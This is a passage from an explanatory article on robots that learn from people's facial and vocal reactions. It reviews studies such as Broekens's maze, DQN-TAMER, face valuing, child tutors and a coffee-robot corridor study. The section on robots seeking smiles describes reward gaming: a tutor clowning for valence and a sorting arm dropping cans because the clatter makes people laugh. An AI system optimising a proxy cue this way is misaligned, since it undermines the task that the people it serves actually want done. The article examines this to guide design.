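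Kate Candon told AIhub that she had admired EMPATHIC and had at first wanted to use only implicit feedback, but changed direction after finding it "just so hard" to learn from alone. One reason she gives in her dissertation, *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* (Candon, 2026), is that a person who shares a task with an agent may be reacting to their own actions. The system in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines button presses with what people do while making a pizza with a robot, and doesn't use faces.

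*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) argues that decoders, with or without access to the task, learn only which observations go together. A decoder might find that people who stand close to a robot rate it as more competent, but the robot would not necessarily earn a better rating by bringing people closer. The paper proposes a causal Bayesian network, a model of which factors influence which others, so that a robot can estimate how changing its behaviour would affect people's opinion of it.

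## Learning a behaviour from decoded cues

Once a decoder has turned a frown into a number, such as −1, the designer must decide how the learning algorithm uses it. EMPATHIC used its decoder's output to update a belief about which reward function the person had in mind. Other researchers have added the number to the task reward, predicted it, as TAMER does, learned which rewards tend to follow a given face, or used predicted smiles to decide where to explore.

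### Adding the cue to the task reward

The simplest method is to add the reward from the person's cues to the reward from the task. In *Affect and Learning*, Broekens (2007) tested this on a simulated robot that had to find food in a small maze. Food was worth 10 and everywhere else was worth 0. An observer watched on a screen, wearing nine blue stickers so that a webcam could track their face. A deliberate smile counted as a small reward and a deliberate fearful face as an equal penalty.

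The robot learned with a version of Q-learning:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r*_task + *r*_human + γ*Q*(*s*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *Q*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the next state, α is the learning rate, which Broekens set to 1, and γ is the discount, which he set to 0.99. Suppose the next state's value and the task reward are both 0. The action's new value is then 0 without a smile and 2 with a smile worth 2. Later updates pass this value back, so the preceding action can reach a value of 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. The robot therefore also learns to go to places where the observer smiles.

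In each run, the robot had to find the food 200 times. Broekens compared 200 runs without an observer with 15-run averages for three kinds of feedback:

- Faces worth ±0.5, from the 20th to the 30th search.
- Faces worth ±2, from the 20th to the 25th search.
- Faces worth ±2, from the 29th to the 45th search. The robot also trained a network to predict this feedback, and used the predictions as reward once the observer had stopped.

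In all three versions, the robot needed fewer steps while the observer was reacting. The advantage then faded in the first two but lasted in the third. The prediction network is a plausible reason it lasted, but the third version also had the longest period of feedback. Broekens reports no significance test.

The observer's facial expressions counted as feedback in only one part of the maze, where the simulation slowed to one action per second. Broekens set this limit because two hours of smiling at a screen left the observer with burning eyes and aching facial muscles. He acknowledges that a reward given by button halfway to the food would obviously help too, but argues that people find facial expressions a more natural way to respond to a robot.

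Adding smiles to the reward could also have trapped the robot in a loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, a smile worth 2 at every step adds up to 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, 20 times the value of the food. Broekens's algorithm prevented this by keeping each new value between the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so an endless series of smiles was worth no more than 2.

Face-tracking software has since replaced the stickers, and Li and colleagues interpreted expressions using a trained network, with data from 498 people, instead of the fixed rule. Researchers still add decoded signals to task rewards, as Kim and colleagues did with those from brain recordings.

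### Predicting the cue as immediate feedback

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, kept the person's feedback separate from the task reward. One neural network, *Q̂*, learns the long-term task reward by a standard method called a deep Q-network (DQN). A second network, *Ĥ*, learns to predict the person's feedback, as in TAMER. When feedback *f* of +1 or −1 arrives, the second network reduces the loss

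*L* = Σ (*Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) − *f*)²,

summed over the recent steps that the feedback might refer to. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

α_q *Q̂*(*s*, *a*) + α_h *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*).

Both weights start at 1, but α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, falling to one half after about 6,900 steps and to one hundredth after about 46,000. The person therefore guides the early exploration, and the task reward determines the final behaviour. For example, if *Ĥ* is 0.6 for turning left and −0.4 for turning right, and *Q̂* starts at 0 for both, the agent first turns left. Much later, when α_h is 0.01 and *Q̂* has reached 0.3 for left and 0.5 for right, the totals are 0.306 and 0.496, so the agent turns right.

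The main experiments used programs that imitated observers. In an 8-by-8 maze, the program approved of moves that brought the agent closer to the goal and disapproved of others. Its feedback could arrive up to two steps late, go missing, or stop after 30 attempts. Adding the feedback to the task reward helped an ordinary DQN agent when there were no delays, but gave no clear benefit when there were. An agent that learned only from feedback stopped improving when the feedback stopped, while DQN-TAMER continued to improve and performed best.

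These results don't show that separate networks are always better than adding the rewards. The agent that added the rewards treated late feedback as if it were immediate, whereas DQN-TAMER spread each piece of feedback over the last three steps. A fairer comparison would have given both agents the same way of handling delayed feedback.

Real faces appeared only in a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze. Software classified the person's expression, and the car received +1 for "happy" and −1 for anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness. The software got the sign wrong about 15 percent of the time. Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned well, but they give no figures for its learning.

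Random errors at this rate need not prevent learning. The average feedback would be 0.85 − 0.15 = +0.7 for a good action and −0.7 for a bad one, so the network would still rank the actions correctly after enough examples. Consistent errors would not average out, for example if a person laughed every time the car hit a particular wall. Cui and colleagues later replaced the preset link between emotions and feedback with a decoder trained to predict reward.

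### Learning which rewards follow a face

In DQN-TAMER, a smile is feedback on what the agent has just done. In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) instead used the face as the agent's state and took the reward from a button. The agent learned how much reward to expect after each facial expression, so nobody had to assign a value to a smile in advance.

The task was a simulation inspired by prosthetic hands. The agent had to choose a grip that suited the object and then move forward to grasp it. If the user disliked what the agent was doing, they pressed the button, which gave a reward of −5 and sent the agent back to the start. Every other step, including the last, earned 0.

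A camera tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth. Let *x* be the pattern they form. The agent used Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, whose basic update is

*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← *Q*(*x*, *a*) + α[*r* + *Q*(*x*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*x*, *a*)],

where *x*′ and *a*′ are the next face and the next action. If moving forward while the user looks unhappy leads to a button press 90 percent of the time, the expected reward is about −4.5. If the press follows only 5 percent of the time when the user looks pleased, it is about −0.25. The agent therefore learned to keep switching grips until the user gave an approving "go ahead" expression.

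In the hardest test, the agent chose among five grips and was given a new object in each of 15 attempts. Over five runs, the user pressed the button an average of 137.4 times per run for this agent and 623.6 times for one that couldn't see their face, or about 9 presses per object instead of 42. With only two grips, the agent that couldn't see the face did better because it could learn quickly from the button alone.

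The user didn't know which agent they were training, which is a strength of the experiment. But there was only one user, who was well trained and was told to be as expressive as possible with simple, repeatable faces. The comparison agent was also at a serious disadvantage, because the right grip was the one that matched the object's width, and this agent received only a label for each object. A label it hadn't seen gave it no information about which grip to use, while the object's width would have.

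The face-valuing agent never learned which grip suited which object either. It could handle new objects because the user recognised the right grip, so it would need to see the user's face every time. Veeriah and colleagues also needed button presses to teach the agent what expressions meant, whereas EMPATHIC later did not need them.

### Using predicted smiles to explore

A robot can also use a model of people's smiles when nobody is watching it. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) recorded five people driving a simulated vehicle around a large maze for an average of 11 minutes each, told only to explore. The researchers trained a network to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling. The drivers smiled spontaneously, but in reaction to their own driving rather than a robot's.

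A second network had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. For the current view *x*, it gave a probability *f*(*x*, *a*) to each of five steering angles *a*. The vehicle chose the angle with the highest value of

*f*(*x*, *a*) + *w* · *h*(*x*, *a*),

where *h*(*x*, *a*) is the smile prediction for the view in that direction and *w* is a weight, which the researchers set to 6. Suppose the imitation network gives 0.7 to driving straight on and 0.2 to turning left, while the predicted chances of a smile are 0.10 and 0.25. The totals are 1.3 and 1.7, so the vehicle turns left.

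The researchers let each policy drive for 2,000 seconds and moved the vehicle to a random place after each collision. One comparison policy used predictions of the body's fight-or-flight response instead of smiles.

| Policy | Average drive (seconds) | Area per drive (m²) | Area per second (m²) | Collisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random steering | 7.57 | 108 | 14.23 | 230 |
| Imitation | 52.87 | 727 | 13.75 | 38 |
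| Imitation and fight-or-flight response | 87.63 | 953 | 10.87 | 23 |
| Imitation and smiles | 79.76 | 1,059 | 13.28 | 27 |

Compared with imitation alone, adding smiles made drives 51 percent longer, increased the area covered per drive by 46 percent and reduced collisions by 29 percent. The vehicle explored more on each drive because it took longer to crash, but it covered slightly less area per second. The researchers chose the weight by repeating the driving experiment with different values, which may have made the result look better than it would on a new maze.

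The experiment doesn't show that the smiles were useful. The network may simply have learned to prefer open views, which would also prevent collisions. The researchers could have checked this by retraining the network with the smile recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the views.

The smile bonus is an *intrinsic reward*, which an agent generates for itself instead of receiving from the task. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses other kinds, including rewards for surprising observations. An agent can earn these by keeping a randomly changing display switched on, even though the agent has nothing more to learn from it. Cui and colleagues trained a decoder to predict task reward instead of smiles.

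### Tutors that take children's expressions as reward

Some robots have used measured expressions as reward outside the laboratory. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills*, put a furry robot the size of a teddy bear in three preschool classrooms for two months. Children aged three to five played a tablet game that taught Spanish words, with the robot as their teammate. A phone beside the robot analysed their faces and estimated *valence* (how positive or negative they seemed), from −100 to 100, and engagement, from 0 to 100. The reward was

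*r* = 0.4 · (valence + 100)/2 + 0.6 · engagement.

One extra point of engagement counted as much as three points of valence. The robot used Sarsa to learn when to act excited, thoughtful or frustrated, when to laugh or yawn, and when to do nothing. For half the children included in the final analysis, it kept its starting policy, which mostly mirrored the child's mood.

The researchers analysed data from 18 of the 34 children, nine in each group. They excluded seven who had completed fewer than three sessions and nine who were still learning English and did not follow the spoken instructions. Between the first and last sessions, average valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 points with the other robot (p = 0.025). The standard error was 6 points in each group, so the fall was clearer than the rise, which could easily be chance.

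The robot's behaviour had little effect on engagement, which made up most of the reward. Of the nonverbal behaviours tested, only the yawn was followed by a significant change in engagement, which fell while valence rose. The robot's policies came to differ greatly between children, but were still changing after seven sessions.

The children learned some Spanish words, especially those the game repeated most. But the reward did not include word learning, and Gordon and colleagues did not compare word learning between the groups. The study gives some evidence that a robot can learn to keep children happier, but none that this helps them learn more Spanish.

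Li and colleagues describe a similar chess companion, which Leite and colleagues tested with 40 children. The robot chose among ways of showing empathy, and its reward was the change in the child's valence after each one. This way, the robot was not rewarded just because a child was already cheerful.

### When the robot learns to seek smiles

A tutor rewarded for the child's valence could learn to clown around while the child stops practising. It would still earn a high reward, because the reward doesn't depend on how much Spanish the child learns. Any robot that treats a cue as its goal has the same problem, because it learns to produce the cue, and doing the task well is only one way to do that.

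Suppose the sorting arm can put a can in the recycling, put it in the general waste, or drop it on the floor with a clatter. The person wants cans recycled, but the clatter makes them laugh.

| Action | Chance of a smile if the person wants cans recycled | Chance of a smile if they want cans in the general waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recycling bin | 30% | 10% |
| General waste | 10% | 30% |
| Floor | 60% | 60% |

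If the arm gets a reward of 1 for each smile, it learns values of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the three actions, so it drops every can on the floor. A better smile detector would not help, because the person really is smiling, and more practice would only make the arm's estimates of these values more precise.

Now suppose the arm treats smiles as evidence about a hidden reward function. It starts by giving two candidates, "recycling" and "general waste", a probability of 50 percent each. Under both, the correct bin is worth +1, while the wrong bin and the floor are worth −1. A smile at a can on the floor doesn't change the arm's belief, because it is equally likely under both candidates. A smile at a can in the recycling raises the probability of "recycling" to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 75 percent. The recycling bin then has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, compared with −0.5 for the general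 waste and −1 for the floor. The arm therefore recycles the can, even though it would get more smiles by dropping it.

This design works only if its assumptions about smiles are right. Suppose the designer adds a third candidate, "the person wants cans on the floor", and assumes that people smile after 30 percent of the actions they want and 10 percent of the others. The arm drops ten cans and detects six smiles. This multiplies the odds of "floor" against either of the other candidates by 3⁶ × (0.7/0.9)⁴ ≈ 267. If all three candidates started out equally likely, the probability of "floor" is then more than 99 percent. To avoid this mistake, the designer has to know that people smile at a clatter whatever they want done with the can.

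The same laugh would have different effects in the four designs described above.

| Use of the cue | Effect of a smile at a dropped can | What could limit the harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added to the task reward | Raises the value of dropping cans and of the actions that lead to it | A task reward large enough to outweigh the smiles |
| Predicted as immediate feedback | Makes the robot expect praise for dropping cans | A shrinking weight on feedback, as in DQN-TAMER |
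| Used as the state, with a button as reward | Makes dropping cans attractive if smiles have usually meant that no button press would follow | The person presses the button anyway |
| Predicted to guide exploration | None, unless the training recordings included similar smiles | A smaller weight on predicted smiles |

The safeguards in the first two rows require a task reward that the designer already knows how to write. If the person's face is the robot's only source of reward, neither safeguard is available.

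### Reactions and large pretrained models

Robots increasingly use large models trained on many tasks, both to choose actions and to judge progress. Few systems from 2025 and 2026 appear to give these models people's facial or vocal reactions as a source of reward. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes VLAC, which compares two camera observations with a written goal to estimate how much progress the robot has made between them and whether the task is finished. People help it learn by providing demonstrations and guiding its exploration, but its reward doesn't depend on how they react. Lee and colleagues' EDITH system uses gaze and gestures to work out what the person wants next, rather than to judge what the robot has done.

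Researchers who tune large models on human opinions still usually ask for those opinions directly. In *Generating Natural and Expressive Robot Gestures through Iterative Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Salim and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to write gesture code for Pepper, a humanoid robot. Over five rounds, 250 people watched videos of the gestures and rated them from 1 to 5 for expressiveness, relevance and fluidity. The researchers tuned the model on these ratings between rounds. They mention that nonverbal cues can serve as a reward, but they did not record the viewers' faces.

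Research on robot learning in general shows a similar preference for explicit feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reviewed 20 studies of people and robots published between 2020 and 2025. They list evaluations entered on a screen among the most common methods. They cite one study for feedback from behaviour recorded by cameras and sensors, and another for feedback from brain signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) also notes that most methods for learning from human feedback rely heavily on explicit signals such as button presses.

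A model like VLAC could make decoded reactions more useful by supplying the task reward that a face alone does not. If someone tells the arm to "sort the cans", the model can detect whether each can has reached a bin. The person's frown could then help the robot learn what the instruction left out, such as where to put a can that is still half full of soup. The robot would need to treat the frown as evidence about what the person wants. Otherwise, it could learn to avoid frowns by leaving the difficult cans on the table.

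## Finding out what the person is reacting to

A decoder can identify a frown correctly and still mislead the robot if something other than the robot's behavior caused the frown. In *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied a situation where this happens easily. They recorded 194 people by webcam playing Space Invaders online with a computer-controlled partner. The participants were not teaching the partner, which was an on-screen spaceship rather than a robot.

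Each player scored points for aliens destroyed on the left side of the screen, whoever shot them, and the partner scored for those on the right. In one game, the partner twice came over to help while it still had aliens of its own to shoot. In the other, it came over only after clearing its own side. The researchers did not ask anyone to cooperate, compete or be expressive. Afterwards, 60 percent of the players preferred the late helper, 26 percent the early one, and 14 percent had no preference.

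Software measured 17 action units in each video frame, plus the player's gaze direction, head position and head rotation. The researchers summarised each game in 59 numbers, using the average, maximum and spread of each action unit and the spread of the gaze and head measurements. They then trained four kinds of program to predict each player's preference, using data from the other 193 players. Always guessing "late" gave an F1 score of 0.25. The best program scored 0.52 from the players' questionnaire answers, 0.56 when it also had the nonverbal cues, and 0.60 when it had the game log as well.

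The cues therefore added something, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The questionnaire asked how much people had liked each partner's behaviour, so its answers nearly reveal what the programs had to work out. The researchers report no program that used cues alone, and one of the four programs did worse with cues than without. They also report the best result for each type of input, and the options they describe allow 80 ways of combining the cues with the questionnaire but only four ways of using the questionnaire alone. The best score tends to be higher by luck when more options are tried.

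Candon told Robohub that players sometimes had very big reactions to something they had done themselves. Her example is a single clip of the woman who looked upset after losing her first life, and the study did not count how many strong reactions were to the player's own actions. The gaze measurements couldn't have identified these reactions, because they recorded how much a player's eyes moved, not which spaceship the player was watching.

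### How stray reactions weaken a cue

Even an unambiguous frown loses value when other things can cause it. Take the person at the sorting table who frowns after 30 percent of the arm's bad actions and 10 percent of its good ones when nothing else is going on. Now suppose that noise in the room makes them frown during 20 percent of the arm's actions, good or bad. If the two causes are independent, then

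P(frown | bad) = 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.44,

P(frown | good) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28.

If half the arm's actions are bad, a frown now raises the probability that an action was bad from 50 to 61 percent. In a quiet room, a frown would raise it to 75 percent. If the person is also reading annoying messages, and other causes make them frown during 60 percent of the arm's actions, a frown raises it only to 53 percent.

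A robot that can tell when the person is distracted doesn't have to discard any frowns. It can learn a lot from a frown in a quiet room and very little from one over a phone. Otherwise, it has to use one average ratio for every frown, which makes it too confident when the person is distracted and too cautious when they are not.

Explicit feedback can also depend on things other than the robot's behavior. When Candon asked the people who had played beside a humanoid robot why they gave it feedback, 30 percent included "randomly" among their reasons. Four people wrote that they had praised the robot when it was doing better than they were, so their feedback depended partly on their own play.

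### A coffee robot in a university corridor

Most studies of reactions to robots take place in laboratories, where there is little else to react to. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot arm in the hallway of a university building. It ran for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no experimenter watching. Customers ordered on a touch screen and paid on the honour system, and the robot did not learn from them. Signs and tape marked the area where cameras and a microphone recorded, and participants gave consent on the screen before ordering.

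The robot sometimes made one of four planned errors, such as brewing without a capsule or failing to pick up the full cup. It corrected these automatically. It also made unplanned errors, which it could not correct.

The researchers collected 39 complete interactions with 49 people, 26 with individuals and 13 with groups of two to seven. There were 43 errors, spread over 25 interactions, and people reacted to all but one of the errors (97.67 percent). This doesn't show that a robot could recognise errors from reactions, because people also reacted to many other things. The two coders also knew when each error had happened, so they knew where to look for a response.

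The first reaction came an average of 18.81 seconds after someone could have noticed the error, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds. Since delays can't be negative here, a standard deviation almost twice the average means that some reactions came very late. The typical delay was probably much shorter than the average. The 6.4-second window that Cui and colleagues used for their taxi game would miss those late reactions. The visible reaction lasted 9.48 seconds on average.

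In 14 of the 22 errors that the robot did not recover from immediately, people reacted again to later steps. In one interaction, the arm dropped a capsule on the floor, made the movements of loading it anyway, closed the machine and brewed plain water. If the robot attributed a later reaction to its most recent action, it would learn that pressing the brew button was wrong, when the mistake was dropping the capsule.

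### Which cues set errors apart

The first column of figures below gives the percentage of the 43 errors that prompted each behaviour. The second gives the percentage of the 39 interactions in which the behaviour occurred at least once outside an error.

| Behaviour | After errors (% of errors) | Outside errors (% of interactions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling | 60 | 62 |
| Laughing | 35 | 33 |
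| Leaning in | 47 | 41 |
| Gesturing with the hands | 30 | 38 |
| Talking to others in the group | 51 | 33 |
| Shocked expression | 23 | 3 |
| Grimacing | 21 | 0 |
| Freezing | 14 | 0 |
| Physically helping the robot | 44 | 0 |
| Looking away | 23 | 56 |
| Using a phone | 5 | 38 |
| Recording the robot | 7 | 44 |

Shocked expressions and grimaces are the facial cues that best distinguish errors from everything else. People grimaced after about nine errors and never outside one. But there were only 39 interactions, so grimaces could still occur outside errors in up to about 8 percent of interactions. Each expression was also absent after many errors, with nearly four out of five drawing no grimace. Physical help was more common, but people usually help only once they have decided that something is wrong. The robot could not recognise the help, and some attempts to help caused new errors.

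The columns in this table cover different lengths of time, so smiles may be more useful than they look. A reaction to an error lasted under ten seconds, while an average interaction lasted 5.43 minutes, long enough for about 34 such reactions. If people smiled at random in only 3 percent of ten-second stretches outside errors, about 64 percent of interactions would still include a smile, close to the 62 percent in the table. On those assumptions, a smile would be about 20 times as likely after an error as in an ordinary stretch of the same length. Real smiles come in bunches, so the true figure could be very different, and these columns don't give enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio.

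Comparing one cue with another is safer, because every cue has the same two denominators. By that comparison, a grimace distinguishes errors better than a smile does. A smile might still show that something has happened, but people also smiled when the robot worked correctly, and at friends, passers-by and their phones. A robot could not use a smile alone to decide whether to raise or lower its rating of an action.

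### Groups, phones and novelty

People in groups reacted more, and to more things, than people on their own. Every group member showed some response to errors, while some people on their own did not. Someone in a group also volunteered information, such as what had gone wrong or why, about 22 of 23 errors (96 percent), compared with 3 of 20 (15 percent) when one person was alone. One customer suggested that the arm had not pressed hard enough to puncture the capsule, an explanation that a robot could use more easily than a frown.

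The extra conversation also brought in much more that had nothing to do with the robot.

| Sentences per minute | Groups | One person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volunteered information about the robot or the task | 2.81 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated to the robot or the task | 4.18 | 0.10 |

Groups produced about 14 times as much useful speech and about 40 times as much irrelevant speech. A microphone beside a group therefore collects more information, but each sentence, laugh or groan is less likely to concern the robot. One person's reaction can also set off another's, so a single joke can make five people laugh.

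Phones reduce the signal because someone who is reading one may not see what the robot does. In 38 percent of interactions, people used a phone when the robot was not making an error. A phone in front of the face also blocks the camera's view of it. This happened often because people liked to film the robot, which they did in 44 percent of interactions.

Filming was partly a sign of novelty. People also clapped, smiled and gave a thumbs up, and these reactions may have expressed delight at seeing a robot make coffee at all. A decoder that took them as praise would learn to rate the arm's first-day actions highly regardless of their quality. This misleading enthusiasm fades on repeat visits, but so does attention. Of the seven people who came back, one of them seven times, five stopped filming and three paid less attention, walking off or looking at their phones while the arm worked.

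### When an expected error doesn't happen

Three of the seven returning customers reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time". Another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. Customers also reacted this way within single visits, when the robot made an error with the first cup but not the second.

The robot caused these reactions, but they depend on its history as well as its latest action. A system that treats leaning in as a sign of trouble would flag the successful attempt as a failure. A system that treats the thumbs up as reward would rate picking up a capsule more highly after a failure than if the robot had never failed. This fits the virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, in which people rated the same step differently depending on how well they expected the dog to behave.

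Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, found that expectations played a similar role with a robotic crash cart, a hospital trolley that holds emergency supplies. A hidden operator made it fail in planned ways while 41 people tried to find items. Participants reported less confusion and more frustration as failures accumulated, and they associated surprise and relief with the cart's successes. A decoder trained on reactions to first failures may therefore rely on signs of confusion that have faded by the fourth failure. Its input should at least include the robot's recent actions and whether they succeeded.

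### Checking whether the robot was moving

The simplest filter uses data that every robot already has about its own movement. Stiber and colleagues' laboratory error detector ignores a reaction unless the robot is moving or has moved in the past three seconds. This should remove frowns at a message that arrives while the arm is idle. In a study of 28 people, 14 of whom used this version, it detected every error that users noticed, but that total includes errors that people reported aloud. The researchers did not measure how many false alarms the movement check prevented or how many real reactions it discarded.

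The check has two gaps. One of the planned errors in that study was a seven-second pause with an object in the gripper, and the rule ignores any facial reaction that begins more than three seconds into such a pause. The check also can't establish that the robot caused a reaction, although it can rule the robot out, and this is a problem with robots that are rarely still. If a coffee-making arm has moved on to its next step, a customer's laugh at a friend's joke will pass the check, and so will a delayed reaction to an error the arm made 20 seconds earlier.

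A designer can use a more specific event instead. Candon and colleagues separated video of the partner's visits to the player's side from video of the rest of the game, including 100 frames, or just under seven seconds, before and after each visit. *REACT* applies a similar division to recordings of 72 people who each played six games with a robot. This picks out the moments when the partner's behaviour mattered most, but a player can still lose a life during a visit and react to that instead.

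### Following the person's eyes

The coffee study proposes using gaze to work out what caused a reaction but does not test the idea. Some of its observations support the idea. People leaned in because of what the robot was doing and looked away because of passers-by. If someone watches the gripper, sees the can fall and then grimaces, the falling can explains the grimace better than a phone they haven't looked at.

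A rule that counted only reactions from people facing the robot would discard good evidence. People looked away after 23 percent of the coffee robot's errors, and the dance teachers in the study by Hayes and colleagues glanced away more often during mistakes. A better rule would use where the person was looking just before the reaction began. This still fails when the person reacts to a sound, or watches the robot while thinking about something else. It also requires a camera that can track someone's eyes across a room, and head direction is a crude substitute when a phone and a robot are close together.

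### Giving the decoder the scene

A decoder that receives the scene can use more than gaze and movement. *Context2* (Candon and Vázquez, 2022) describes a robot helping someone cook. If the person smiles just after the robot hands them a spoon, they may be pleased with the help, but the same smile may mean they feel awkward if the robot has only been watching them.

One proposal is to learn a function *r*(*s*, *a*_R, *a*_H), which gives a value from 0 to 1 for how positively the person perceived the robot's action *a*_R. The state *s* describes the surroundings, the robot and the person's internal state, and *a*_H is what the person was doing. Including *a*_H lets the function distinguish a player who has just flown into an alien from one whose partner has just got in the way. The robot can't observe the person's internal state, though, and has to estimate it from the same ambiguous cues.

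The Space Invaders results give modest support. Adding the game log raised the best score from 0.56 to 0.60, but also adding players' demographic details did not improve the program that scored 0.60. The log recorded every frame of the game, but the researchers gave the programs only totals, such as how many lives a player had left at the end. The programs therefore could not match a particular frown to a life lost half a second earlier, so they could not filter that frown out.

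Current vision-language models, which take in images or video and answer in text, can describe a scene without a specially written log. Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested two versions of Gemini 2.5 on 36 clips of people making a bird feeder while a robot fetched and removed materials. They scored each model's description of the person's emotions by how similar it was in meaning to descriptions from human observers. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.860, and a combination of a facial-expression classifier and an object detector scored 0.771. The classifier tended to rate people who were concentrating as more negative than the observers did.

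Part of the gap came from the format, because Gemini wrote sentences, as the observers had, while the other system produced lists of labels. When the researchers had Gemini produce labels too, its score fell to 0.810. For the emotion label alone, the scores were 0.808 and 0.799, which was not a statistically significant difference. Gemini's descriptions also seem to have erred in the other direction, sounding more positive than the observers'. The researchers did not test Gemini on faces alone, so they can't say how much the surroundings contributed.

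In a second study, 40 people assembled bags of sweets with a delivery robot that deliberately stopped too far away. Gemini's descriptions were less similar to what people said they felt than in the first study, scoring 0.693, although the task was also different. Each analysis took 6.82 seconds, which is too slow to stop an arm before it drops a jar, but a robot that is learning can store the time of each reaction and adjust its ratings later. The larger limitation is that the researchers asked the model only what emotion the person was expressing. To use that emotion as feedback, a robot must also identify what the person was reacting to, and the study did not test whether the model could do this.

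### Giving more weight to shared reactions

Stiber and colleagues also suggest that a robot could trust a reaction more when several people in a group share it. Everyone can see a cup fall, but if one person frowns at a message, the others probably won't. The coffee study did not test this either.

The benefit of watching several people depends on whether they react independently. If each of two people is three times as likely to frown after a bad action as after a good one, and they react separately, two frowns raise the probability that the action was bad from 50 to 90 percent. If the second person frowns only because the first one did, the probability should be 75 percent, the same as after one frown. The robot could give more weight to people who react at almost the same moment and less to those who react after turning to a friend. This would not filter out a shared laugh at a joke, because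 people who hear the joke together also react at almost the same moment.

Voting is also a poor way to learn one person's preferences. If a teacher wants dirty cans in the general waste and three colleagues think that is silly, a robot that follows the majority will learn the colleagues' rule. Shared reactions are more useful for noticing that a cup has fallen than for learning what a particular teacher wants. They were also unavailable in two thirds of the coffee interactions, because the customer was alone.

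### What the scene costs

*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (Bremers, Pabst and colleagues, 2023) notes that people also move their faces when they yawn, sneeze or adjust to bright light. It advises researchers to look for correlations between cues and failures instead of assigning each cue a fixed meaning. This is sensible advice about faces, but a correlation holds only while the mix of causes stays similar. A decoder trained in a quiet laboratory, where people rarely frown at their phones, will treat a frown in a corridor as stronger evidence of failure than it is.

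Adding the scene can correct for this, but it can also limit the decoder to one task, which is why EMPATHIC's designers left the game map out of theirs. The error detector shows the same trade-off in practice. Its model of facial movements, trained on reactions during assembly, also detected errors when people packed boxes. But the language model that interpreted people's speech had instructions that described the task, so the researchers had to rewrite them.

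To limit this drawback, a designer could use the scene only to estimate whether the robot caused the reaction, and use a separate decoder to interpret the face without information about the task. The estimate could rely on facts that apply almost anywhere, such as whether the robot has just acted, whether the person is holding a phone and whether someone has just spoken to them. The arm would then give less weight to a frown at a phone without needing any information about cans. The face decoder would still misinterpret the smile over the spoon, because it would have no information about what the robot had done. It would need some information about the task to interpret that smile, and the designer would then have to check the decoder again whenever the task changed.

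## Testing the decoder on people and tasks it has not seen

Before the sorting arm learns from a stranger's frowns, its designer needs to know how often the decoder will interpret a stranger's expressions correctly. The designer tests this on recordings left out of training, and the choice of recordings affects what the score means.

| Test | Recordings kept back | What the decoder can rely on |
| --- | --- | --- |
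| New moments | Other moments from people in the training data | How these particular people look when something goes wrong, and even their chair and lighting |
| New people | People who contributed nothing to the training data | Reactions that people have in common |
| New tasks | Reactions to a different robot, task or kind of mistake | Reactions that the tasks have in common |

A good score on new moments from the people a decoder was trained on is weak evidence that it will work on new people, because it may have learned individual habits. If one person purses their lips at every mistake and another scratches their chin, the decoder can learn both habits, but neither helps it read a third person who does neither. A good score on new people doesn't show that the decoder will work on new tasks either, because people who flinch at a crash may not flinch at a can in the wrong bin. EMPATHIC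 moved its decoder from the taxi game to the sorting table but kept the same people.

### One decoder, tested on known people and on strangers

Bremers, Parreira and colleagues ran two of these tests on the same decoder. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023), 54 people watched short videos, most of which showed a person or robot failing, while their webcams recorded them. The researchers labelled the frames in three ways and trained BADNet, a small neural network, to detect from a single frame whether the viewer was reacting to a failure.

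| How the researchers labelled frames | F1, new moments from known people | Performance on new people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By hand, when the viewer visibly reacted | 95% | No better than chance |
| By video, failure or no failure | 95% | 64% on average |
| By time, before or after the failure | 90% | No better than chance |

The high scores may be largely due to near-duplicate frames. The videos have 30 frames per second, so neighbouring frames look almost the same. If one frame was in the training data and the next in the test data, the network could classify the second correctly by matching it to the first. When every frame of a video had the same label, the network could also learn to associate that label with how the person happened to sit, for example associating leaning to the left with watching a failure.

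To test the decoder on new people, the researchers held out each of four people in turn. The 64 percent is therefore an average of four scores. One was 86 percent, so the other three averaged about 56 percent.

### New people and a new task together

A robot sold to the public has to work with a new person and a new task at once. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, tested an error detector under both conditions. They trained it on the faces of 19 people who believed they had programmed a robot arm by guiding it through a task. The arm then dropped a box of pasta, as the researchers had planned.

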